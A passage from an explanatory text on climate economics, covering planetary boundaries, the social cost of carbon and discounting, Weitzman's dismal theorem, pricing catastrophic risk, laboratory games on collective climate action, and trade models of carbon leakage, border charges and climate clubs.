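Environmental collapse includes all four and milder disasters, so it must be more likely than anything Ord or Halstead estimated, but nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely it is.

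Very low estimates are also sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning behind them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Halstead has overlooked something important, and that the true risk would then be 1 in 100. This possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the total, ten times Halstead's best guess. An allowance for ignorance of about 1 in 1,000 may therefore be sensible, even if nobody can describe how the catastrophe would happen.

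### What it means to cross a planetary boundary

Scientists have proposed safe limits, called planetary boundaries, for nine processes that keep the Earth stable. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), a yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), finds that people have pushed seven of the nine past their limits. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that four are in a high-risk zone: climate change, the loss of living nature, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

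Crossing a boundary means leaving the range that scientists consider safe, but it does not mean that collapse has begun or become inevitable. A 2023 assessment found that six boundaries had been crossed. Its lead author, Katherine Richardson, said in Mongabay's *New study shows earth may be past the safe operating space* (2023) that this "isn't a guarantee of disaster" and compared it to high blood pressure. Johan Rockström, another author, warned in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary boundaries* (2023) that the planet was losing resilience and moving closer to tipping points. The researchers also wrote that they had no complete theory of when a rising risk becomes a very high one.

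The planetary boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, which the air passed in the late 1980s. World population and output have grown enormously since then, but this is only mildly reassuring, because ice sheets and forests can take decades or centuries to respond fully. Still, the fact that seven boundaries have been crossed cannot be converted into a probability of collapse or a price per tonne for any pollutant.

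### From one tonne to a price

To set a Pigouvian tax on carbon dioxide, a government needs the social cost of carbon, the money value of all present and future damage from emitting one more tonne. Economists calculate it by running a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with a little extra carbon dioxide, and adding up the difference in damage, though simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate.

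1. **Emission.** Somebody emits one extra tonne.
2. **Warming.** UNEP estimates that 200 billion tonnes, about five years of emissions, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. One tonne therefore adds about half a trillionth of a degree. The warming arrives within a decade or so and lasts for centuries.
3. **Damage.** World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose each extra degree lowers it by 2%, or $2.4 trillion. The tonne's share is then $1.20 a year. Suppose this grows by 1% a year along with the economy.
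4. **Discounting.** The model converts each future year's damage into today's money and adds up the results.

In the hundredth year, the damage is about $3.20. Discounted at 2% a year, that is worth 44 cents today ($3.20 / 1.02^100).

| Discount rate | Value today of the hundredth year's damage | Social cost of carbon, all years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44 cents | $120 |
| 3% | 17 cents | $60 |
| 5% | 2 cents | $30 |

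The physical damage is the same in every row. Economists usually build the discount rate r from the formula

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the weight taken off future welfare because it is in the future, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If δ is 1%, η is 1 and income per person grows by 1% a year, the discount rate is 2%. Many philosophers think δ should be close to zero, because a person born in 2150 matters as much as one born today. With δ at zero, the discount rate in this example falls to 1%, the same as the growth rate of damage, and the discounted total grows without limit. Real models avoid this partly because the gas eventually leaves the air, and partly because they cover only a few centuries.

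### Why estimates run from about $50 to over $1,000

The discount rate makes a large difference in a full model. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates of the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 were $120 at a rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas damage unless the law required it. The social cost of carbon is now effectively zero in most federal decisions, although no new evidence about the damage prompted the change.

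Models also differ in which kinds of damage they include. When Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) added damage to the oceans, including losses of coral, fisheries and ports, to one model, its estimate of the social cost of carbon rose from $51 to about $97. Moore and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 1,800 published estimates and found an average of $132 after excluding extreme values. The experts they consulted thought these estimates were too low, partly because models left out important features of the climate and the economy. Adjusting for this raised the average to $283, with a range of $32–874.

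The highest prominent estimate of the social cost of carbon, above $1,200 a tonne, comes from the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig. Most earlier studies compare a country's output in its own hot and cool years. Bilal and Känzig instead use swings in global temperature, which are more closely linked to storms and other extremes, and find that one degree of warming eventually lowers world output by over 20%. A country that bore 20% of such damage would set a price of about $240 out of self-interest alone, so free riding would be a much smaller problem for the largest economies. But the estimate relies on a few decades of a single global temperature record, so oil shocks and recessions that happened to coincide with hot years could distort it.

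Economists also disagree about whether the economy recovers after a hot year. Suppose heat lowers output by 1%. If output returns to normal the next year, the loss is 1% of one year's output. If output stays 1% lower permanently, the total loss is about a hundred times larger, using the 2% discount rate and 1% growth from the example. Economists have only a few decades of data to distinguish these cases.

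*The economic commitment of climate change*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, shows how fragile such statistics can be. It projected that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income within 26 years. Other researchers then found that the results depended heavily on faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the late 1990s. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper in December 2025, after central banks had used its damage estimates in their climate scenarios. The retraction removes one of the more alarming estimates, but the corrected loss was still large, and estimates that use other data are unaffected.

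The social cost of carbon therefore cannot be determined exactly, but almost all of these estimates exceed today's average carbon price, so governments can be fairly confident that carbon prices should rise.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

When economists discount future costs and benefits, they usually assume that people in the future will be richer. If climate change made them much poorer, an extra dollar would be worth more to them than it is to people today, and the discount rate could turn negative. Weitzman studied this case in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and his result is known as the dismal theorem.

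Suppose an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to someone each time their income halves. It is then worth 4 times as much after one halving, 16 times as much after two, and 64 times as much after three. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that future income halves, a 5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 2.5% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on for ever. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and so on. These numbers keep doubling, so their sum is infinite. On this reasoning, people today should give up almost everything they have to pass a single guaranteed dollar to the future.

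If each further halving were ten times less likely than the one before, the numbers would be 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, and would add up to only about 0.67. The sum is infinite when the probability of worse outcomes falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. Economists say such a distribution has a fat tail.

The theorem therefore depends on two main assumptions, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero and that the tail is fat enough. Weitzman argued that ignorance makes the tail fat. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and even less on what extreme warming would do, so they cannot rule out very bad outcomes as firmly as they could if they knew the true odds.

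William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models of the climate and the economy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions are very restrictive. If an extra dollar's value has a ceiling, or if the probabilities shrink fast enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. If that value had no ceiling, people would spend without limit to remove any tiny risk of ruin, such as a large asteroid strike, and they don't. Warming also takes decades, so governments can learn and change course. In Nordhaus's analysis, a catastrophe requires a very sensitive climate, severe damage and a failure to respond, all together.

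Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the mathematics rather than from anything known about the climate. Weitzman did not take it literally either, and suggested limiting how bad the loss could be, but the answer then depends on the limit chosen. If income in the example can fall no lower than a sixteenth of its normal level, the sum is 6. If it can fall to about a thousandth, the sum is 409. Economists cannot determine from data which floor to use. Governments are also less likely to change course in time than one might hope, because free riding can delay their response and much of the gas will still be in the air when they act.

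### Can existential damage have a price?

It is at least possible to calculate a price for damage on this scale, though some people conclude that it cannot have one. Suppose the next 2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about fifty years of emissions, carry Ord's 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone, spread equally across the tonnes. Suppose also that each of the 8 billion people alive today is valued at $5 million, in line with the sums that governments use when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. The risk then adds $20 to the social cost of each tonne, or 20 cents if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

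These figures leave out everyone who would have been born later. If we counted a thousand future lives for every person alive now, the $20 would become $20,000 and the 20 cents would become $200. The price depends far more on this moral choice about future lives than on any measurement of the climate. The $20 may also be too low for later tonnes, since a tonne emitted into a world 4°C warmer is probably more dangerous than one emitted today.

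But even if the damage were infinite, a finite tax would be enough, because the tax only has to make the clean option cheaper, as on the fish farms' lake. If a company could remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently for $400 a tonne, in any quantity, a tax of $401 would stop all net emissions, and a tax of $40,000 would do no more. At present nobody can remove nearly enough carbon dioxide, so a tax high enough to end emissions this year would be ruinous. The decision is therefore how fast to cut emissions, and an infinite damage estimate doesn't help with that.

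The main reply is to choose a temperature limit first and then set the price that will meet it. This avoids having to estimate what a flooded city is worth or choose a discount rate for the next three centuries. In UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C, emissions fall 24% by 2035. As an invented example, suppose each percentage point of cuts costs $4 a tonne more than the one before. A price of $96 a tonne would then achieve the 24% cut, while the 45% cut in the lowest scenario for 1.5°C would need $180.

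Governments already use such prices to plan. In 2017 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern concluded that meeting the Paris Agreement's goals would take a carbon price of at least $50–100 a tonne by 2030, alongside other climate policies. The British government values a tonne at about £280 in 2030 when it appraises public projects, based on the cost of reaching its own targets. The two figures differ because they assume different targets and technology, so this method is also uncertain. But if the price is too low, emissions will exceed their planned path within a few years and the government can raise it, whereas a mistake about damage in 2200 may not be discovered until then.

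Somebody still has to choose the limit, which means weighing damage against cost, even if only implicitly. Governments can also miss the limit. Countries adopted the 1.5°C goal in 2015 and can no longer meet it without overshooting first. A limit doesn't remove the risk that worried Weitzman either, since even UNEP's lowest scenario has only a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C. A temperature limit is still a better basis for a carbon price than an estimate of catastrophic damage, mainly because governments can check their progress towards it and correct their mistakes.

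### What a carbon price leaves out

A carbon price acts directly on two of the seven crossed boundaries, because carbon dioxide causes both global warming and most ocean acidification. It can also protect forests if it covers the carbon released when people clear them. It does much less about nitrogen, synthetic chemicals or the loss of species.

When a farmer spreads fertiliser containing 100 kg of nitrogen, the crop takes up roughly half. Some of the rest washes into rivers, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen, and some escapes as ammonia, which harms people's lungs. By the standard estimate, about 1 kg of the nitrogen leaves the field as nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. That warms the climate as much as 430 kg of carbon dioxide, so a price of $100 a tonne on all greenhouse gases would add $43 to the farmer's costs, but it would not charge for the other 49 kg or so of nitrogen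 that the crop didn't take up.

A separate nitrogen tax is harder to design than a carbon tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever somebody emits it, but a kilogram of nitrogen may be nearly harmless in one river and do great damage in a shallow bay. Nitrogen also seeps out of millions of fields, where nobody can meter it. The Netherlands partly solved this in 1998 by having farmers record the nitrogen they bought in fertiliser and feed, subtract what they sold in milk, meat and crops, and pay a levy if the difference was too large. The system ended after the European Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that it did not meet EU rules, which required limits on how much nitrogen farmers could apply.

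Habitat is even harder to price. Two hectares of forest may hold the same amount of carbon, but one may be the last home of a rare frog while the other is a plantation with few native species. A carbon price treats them as equal. A carbon price that covers fossil fuels but not land can even do harm, because it rewards farmers for replacing wild grassland with fuel crops. A government could tax the clearing of habitat, but the right rate would differ from one valley to the next and rise steeply as the last few patches disappeared. No later payment can bring back an extinct species. Governments therefore mostly protect such places with bans and reserves, and officials have to decide place by place which habitat developers can't pay to clear.

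## Laboratory experiments on preventing a shared disaster

Researchers can test whether people act on a shared danger by paying volunteers to play a game in which everyone loses money unless enough of them make a sacrifice. Nobody can rerun the history of the climate under a different treaty, but researchers can change one rule of the game and see whether behaviour changes. They assign players to the rules at random, so a large difference in the results is probably due to the rule.

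### Six players and a target of €120

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed the collective-risk game, which many later experiments have copied. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they know from the start. The fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so players do not get their contributions back.

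A fair share is €20, or €2 a round. The table compares how much a player can expect to take home if everyone pays that share and if nobody pays.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the players were better off on average keeping their money, so the groups in the last row did not really fail. At 90%, they would all have gained a lot by paying, but half the groups still missed the target. A player who gives nothing in the early rounds can hope that the others will make up the difference. If too many players do this, the group can no longer reach the target, and then nobody has a reason to pay.

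*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and then gave players unequal amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players put in a larger share of their money than the richer ones.

The table suggests that greater danger makes people cooperate more, but later evidence is mixed. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues found that greater risk increased cooperation and changed players' views of how much people ought to give (*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*). Vriens and colleagues (2024) compared similar games from before and after the arrival of Covid-19 and found that contributions and norms had hardly changed. That is a weak test, since a pandemic doesn't alter the risk inside the game. But Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) also found no effect in an online game (*Cooperation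 is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*).

The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a newer experiment by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, in which groups of six suffered repeated climate damage over ten rounds. The damage did not reliably make them contribute more, partly because some players deliberately held back. Governments may therefore not cut emissions faster just because floods and heatwaves become more common.

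### When nobody knows where the tipping point is

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise, but real tipping points are uncertain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this uncertainty matters. The experiment divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents, whoever had bought it. But unless the group bought enough chips to avoid the tipping point, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, though neither was binding.

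In the simplest version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. If each student bought 15, the chips cost each of them €6. A student who bought none would save the €6 but lose €15 and some of the chip payments, so students earned more by keeping their pledges as long as the others kept theirs. Eight of the ten groups succeeded. In each of the other two, one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

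Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups from preventing it. All ten groups bought enough chips when a spinning wheel would set the loss between €10 and €20. But when the wheel would set the tipping point, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. All ten groups lost their money, and so did all ten in a version where both the loss and the tipping point were uncertain.

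The reason is that a €1 chip is worth much less than €1 to the student who buys it. Suppose the group already has 180 chips and the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Another chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the buyer also gets 5 cents back, for a total of 20 cents. The ten students together would get €2, so the group should buy all 200 chips, but each student does better to stop after the 10-cent chips. If they all do that, the group has only 100 chips and disaster is still certain. Even a 10-cent chip then returns only 5 cents to its buyer, so a selfish student would buy none.

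A narrower range makes each chip matter more. If L is the loss, c the price of a chip, b its direct payment to each player and R the width of the range, another chip is worth buying when

L/R + b ≥ c.

With a loss of €15, this holds for ranges up to about 15.8 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested both narrower and wider ranges.

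| Tipping point | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the 150th | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and appear to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not completely safe had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the disaster. Widening the range by five chips at each end, to 140–160, made every group fail.

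Better climate science would therefore help only if it located a tipping point quite precisely. Halving the widest range to 50 chips would raise the value of a chip from 20 cents to 35, still far below its price. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews the earlier games and reports that groups with an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

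The formula also implies that uncertainty doesn't always prevent cooperation. If each student had stood to lose €150, a chip would have been worth €1.55 even in the widest range. A large country that faced ruin might therefore have a selfish reason to act long before scientists could locate the threshold. Researchers can't easily test losses this large in a laboratory, because they can't take €150 from a student.

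Communication probably helped the groups that succeeded. In another collective-risk experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, cooperative players kept contributing longer when they could tell one another how they felt about the game and how they expected it to end, but free riders ignored these messages.

### One price for everyone

Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides its own contribution. Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2015), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, argue that countries should instead agree on a common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price. In the example with ten countries, a country that raises its own price by $1 cuts one more tonne and saves itself $10. If all ten raise their prices by $1, they cut ten more tonnes and that country saves $100. It would therefore vote for a common price of $100, although it would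 set a price of only $10 by itself.

Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft add in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that a single price is a natural point for negotiators to settle on, and that each country could still decide how to implement it.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the idea on 500 people in Munich. In the main experiment, groups of four could invest in a shared project. Members had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. They first chose whether to join the negotiations. Some groups then negotiated separate pledges, while others tried to agree unanimously on a tailored amount for each member. In the rest, each negotiator proposed a common minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to all negotiators. The table gives average investment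 as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| What the players negotiated | Agreements enforced | Agreements not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored amount for each player | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum did better without enforcement than either of the other methods did with enforcement. A player could safely propose a high minimum, because nobody had to invest more than the least ambitious player was willing to. Only 43% of negotiations over tailored deals ended in agreement. But when all four players were identical, tailored deals did as well as the common minimum. Real countries are very different, which counts in favour of negotiating one number.

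The game made cooperation easier than it would be for most countries. A player got back 40–80% of any investment even if nobody else invested, whereas a small country gets back almost nothing from its own emissions cuts. This may be why 82% of players joined the talks on a common minimum, although theory predicts that many countries will stay outside a treaty. Adopting the lowest proposal would also fail among nearly 200 countries, because at least one would propose zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a small group of large economies.

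Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, made the same comparison in a more realistic setting. They held six one-day conferences at German and Swiss universities, where students represented nine countries and the European Union. At each conference, one committee negotiated separate pledges and another negotiated a common carbon price. Both kinds of committee announced ambitious goals, but the separate pledges would have cut emissions by an average of only about 5% between 2030 and 2050, compared with about 20% under the common price. The difference was statistically significant only for 2050.

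The common price also had more support, with 93% of delegations backing it compared with 80% for the separate pledges. The delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia feared that a high carbon price abroad would hurt their fuel exports, so they offered to sign if the others accepted a lower price. The organisers had told the common-price committees that the agreement would include a border charge, which made staying out less attractive. That threat, rather than the single price, may explain some of the extra support.

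If countries keep making separate pledges, they could at least revise them more often. The experiment in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* supports this, but not ratcheting, the rule that each new pledge must be at least as ambitious as the last.

### Penalties and retaliation

The threat of exclusion can greatly increase cooperation. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let players vote to expel members of their group, and contributions rose to nearly 100%. Countries can't exclude another country from the benefits of a stable climate, but they can restrict its trade.

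In Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, groups of five students chose whether to make trade depend on contributing to a shared good. Players who contributed then put tariffs on those who did not, who retaliated. In the version with small gains from trade, each player earned 14 points if all five contributed and 9 if none did. A player who alone refused earned 13, so nobody had a reason to leave a full agreement. But a player who alone contributed earned only 2, so nobody had a reason to contribute first. Without the link to trade, refusing always earned 3 points more than contributing.

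The outcome depended on how the group adopted the link. When any one player could impose it, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. In another version, the link took effect only if four of the five players voted for it, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Three-quarters of the groups adopted the link under this rule, and it worked for them. A climate club would therefore be safer with a clause that delays its penalties until enough countries have joined.

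A trade penalty is a stronger incentive when countries have more trade to lose. When the gains from trade were larger, 15 of the 19 groups that used the link succeeded even without such a clause.

*Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment with 315 students in Bologna. They played 30 rounds in groups of three, each with a small, a medium and a large player. Each round, a player received 12 points and either kept or contributed all of them. Contributors could pay 1 point to fine a free rider, who could pay to retaliate. The fine was 8 points for a small player and 2 for a large one, much as trade restrictions hurt small economies more. Players who joined the climate club promised to contribute if at least one other player joined, and to fine anyone who did not contribute.

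Players contributed 56% of the time when they could form a club, compared with 44% in the basic game, but average earnings fell from 14.8 points a round to 13.7. Fines and retaliation took away more points than the extra cooperation added. Small players lost the most, with their earnings falling from 15.3 points to 12.8. A penalty works best when the threat alone is enough, but players in this game often had to impose it.

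Casari and Tavoni also tested a conditional promise without fines. Players could offer to contribute on the condition that somebody else did, but contributions did not rise. Most of those who made the offer would probably have contributed anyway, and the condition let them keep their money when nobody joined them. This seems to contradict the Munich experiment, but the students in Bologna could not talk to one another or negotiate how much to give. Conditional promises may therefore need negotiation to be of much use.

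### From students to governments

Researchers have run many of these games, and *How well do economic games model collective climate action* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 sources. The games are good at showing whether a rule gives people a reason to cooperate and whether they notice it. The percentages they produce are much less informative, because they depend on payoffs that the researchers chose. The players are also mostly students playing for small sums. Those in Bologna earned about €12 for 50 minutes, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player a separate €20 so that nobody could lose their own money.

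Players in most of these experiments decide only for themselves, whereas governments answer to voters. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. When the countries elected representatives, they tended to choose selfish ones, who did well because fairer players covered most of the shortfall. Voters may therefore make free riding worse, though a vote among three students is very different from a national election.

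The games also end within an hour or two, and the players themselves suffer any disaster. In a version of Milinski's game, Jacquet and colleagues (2013) varied when the reward for reaching the target would arrive. Most groups succeeded when they expected the money the next day, but none did when the researchers would instead spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations.

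A player who contributes while others free ride earns less but is not replaced, whereas a steelworks that pays for its emissions while its foreign rivals do not may close. The experiments cannot measure how often such closures would happen or how much carbon leakage would follow.

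## Trade simulations: leakage, border charges and climate clubs

Economists estimate carbon leakage with computer models of world trade. They also use the models to test whether charges on imports would reduce leakage, and whether the threat of tariffs could lead more countries to price carbon.

### How a model predicts leakage

Modellers start with one year's data on what each country's industries produced, what fuel they burned and where they sold their goods. They then add equations for how firms and households respond to prices. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) uses data from 2014 and divides the world into 19 countries and regions with 18 industries each. In its model, if one country's metals become 1% more expensive, the value of its metal sales falls by about 6% relative to its rivals'.

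Next, the modeller raises the carbon price in some of the countries, and the computer searches for new wages and prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Comparing emissions before and after gives the leakage rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions elsewhere / cut in emissions at home.

Most leakage happens through trade in goods or through the fuel market. Suppose a group of countries introduces a carbon price and its emissions fall from 1,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 800 million (all figures here are invented). Its steelworks lose 6 million tonnes of sales to foreign works, which emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, so emissions abroad rise by 12 million tonnes. The group also buys less coal, oil and gas, which lowers the world price of fuel by 1%. The rest of the world, which emits 9,000 million tonnes, then burns 0.2% more fuel and emits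 another 18 million. Emissions have risen by 30 million tonnes elsewhere and fallen by 200 million at home, so the leakage rate is 15% and world emissions are down by 170 million tonnes.

### What the models predict

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collects 310 estimates of leakage from 25 modelling studies. Without a border carbon adjustment, leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%, and no estimate was higher than 41%. With an adjustment, the typical range was −5% to 15% and the average was 6%. A negative rate means emissions also fall abroad, for example because foreign steelworks lose customers in the countries with the charge.

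Fourteen of the 25 studies came from a single project in which several teams compared their models. Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri (2012) summarised the project in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* and concluded that border adjustments can reduce leakage and protect energy-intensive industries, but do little to lower the overall cost of cutting emissions.

Branger and Quirion also estimated how much each assumption matters when the others stay the same.

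| Change in the simulation | Effect on the leakage rate |
|---|---|
| The carbon price covers all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide | −8 points |
| The group grows from Europe to most rich countries plus China (from 15% to 71% of world emissions) | −7 points |
| The group adds a border adjustment | −6 points |
| Buyers switch easily between countries' goods, rather than reluctantly | +3 points |

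These and a few other assumptions account for only about half of the variation between estimates. Branger and Quirion could not explain the rest, which comes from differences between the models.

A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), reports higher leakage, with modelled rates averaging 27% and ranging from −8% to 90%. Many of the studies behind this average cover only electricity or one carbon-intensive industry, where leakage can be severe. In one model, the rate for California's trading system was 45%, because power stations in neighbouring states can supply the same electricity. Whole-economy models gave rates 17 percentage points lower than the others. In the older review they gave rates about 6 points higher, probably because most single-industry models at that time left out the fuel market.

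In both reviews, a border adjustment lowers the leakage rate by 6–8 percentage points, and leakage shrinks as more countries take part. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through trade in goods falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort.

Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, reports that in models, the risk of leakage grows as carbon prices rise and free permits end. Chen and colleagues find almost no link between the carbon price and the leakage rate. Both could be right, because a higher price may increase both the tonnes that leak and the emissions cut at home, leaving the ratio between them about the same. The modelled rates are at least plausible, since IISD (2024), a think tank, cites two studies of past trade that put actual leakage at 13% and 25%.

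### Why a border charge hardly affects the fuel market

Suppose the group in the example has a carbon price of $50 a tonne and extends it to imports. If making a tonne of foreign steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the importer pays $100 at the border. Foreign and domestic steelworks then face the same carbon price on steel sold inside the group, so the 12 million tonnes of leakage through steel could disappear. That would leave the 18 million tonnes from cheaper fuel and reduce the leakage rate from 15% to 9%. The charge applies only to imports, so it does not cover emissions from people abroad who drive more because petrol is cheap. It may even make fuel slightly cheaper, because foreign steelworks would burn less coal.

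Some leakage through goods would probably remain too, because the group's steelworks also sell to countries outside it, where they compete with works that pay nothing for carbon. Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli (2024), in *The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies*, point out that a charge on imports equalises carbon costs only in the home market. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, refunding the carbon price on exports lowers leakage by another 4 points. Extending the border charge from heavy industry to all goods lowers it by 11 points, but customs officials would then have to estimate the emissions from making every imported product.

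In simulations by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, border taxes were a weak substitute for carbon prices in countries that refuse to set their own. When governments set only domestic carbon prices in their own interest, world emissions fell by 5.4%. Adding the border taxes that best served each country's own people cut the remaining emissions by 1.3%. A worldwide carbon price equal to the full damage from emissions, which Farrokhi and Lashkaripour put at $156 a tonne, would have cut emissions by 41%. The border taxes therefore achieved only 3.4% of the further reduction that a worldwide price would have brought.

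They give three reasons. First, the tax in their model depends on the average emissions of a country's whole industry, so a foreign plant that installs cleaner equipment pays the same as before. A charge based on each plant's own emissions, which the European Union uses where it can, would partly solve this. Second, industries that trade little, with trade worth less than 15% of their output, produce over 80% of all emissions from production. Third, cheaper fuel leads countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia to burn more of it.

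A border adjustment can therefore help a country keep its own carbon price, but it is a poor substitute for carbon prices abroad.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) uses trade to change governments' policies rather than their exporters' costs. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can impose through a tax or a trading system. They then charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A charge based on the carbon content of imports would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a charge would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

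In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the other rich countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The table gives the United States' yearly gains and losses in billions of 2011 dollars.

| Tariff on outsiders | US decision | Cost of cuts | Avoided damage | Effect of tariffs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | 0 | +7.0 |
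| None | Joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4% | Stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| 4% | Joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | +36.7 | +35.5 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the climate club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if the club imposes a 4% tariff. Most of that difference comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing imports from countries still outside. When a large group of buyers imposes a small tariff, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business, so they pay part of the tariff. This makes the threat of a tariff more believable than a threat to abandon a climate treaty, which would hurt the countries that carried it out.

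Nordhaus ran the model for 15 countries and regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Each carbon price equalled the assumed damage from a tonne of emissions.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if everyone joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% for over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | 10% is not enough for everyone to join |

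With no tariff, no country joined the club at any carbon price. The club broke up even when Nordhaus started with all the countries that had binding Kyoto Protocol targets. This matches the theory that stable coalitions are small, though Nordhaus uses a stricter test of stability, which requires that no group of countries could gain by joining or leaving together.

The club fails at $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price, while the tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's damage would set a price of $2.50 by itself when the right price is $25, and $10 when the right price is $100. To join, it must therefore raise its price by $90 instead of $22.50, and each further tonne is more expensive to cut than the last. In the earlier example with ten countries, doubling the damage from each tonne doubles the right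 price from $100 to $200. If the other nine keep their price unchanged when a country leaves, the doubling also quadruples what that country gains by leaving, from $4,050 to $16,200. A tariff just large enough to keep it in at $100 would be far too small at $200.

When few countries join a climate club, an outsider faces tariffs in only a few markets, so it has less reason to join. In the simulations with medium tariffs, a club with a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower global average price than one with a target of $50.

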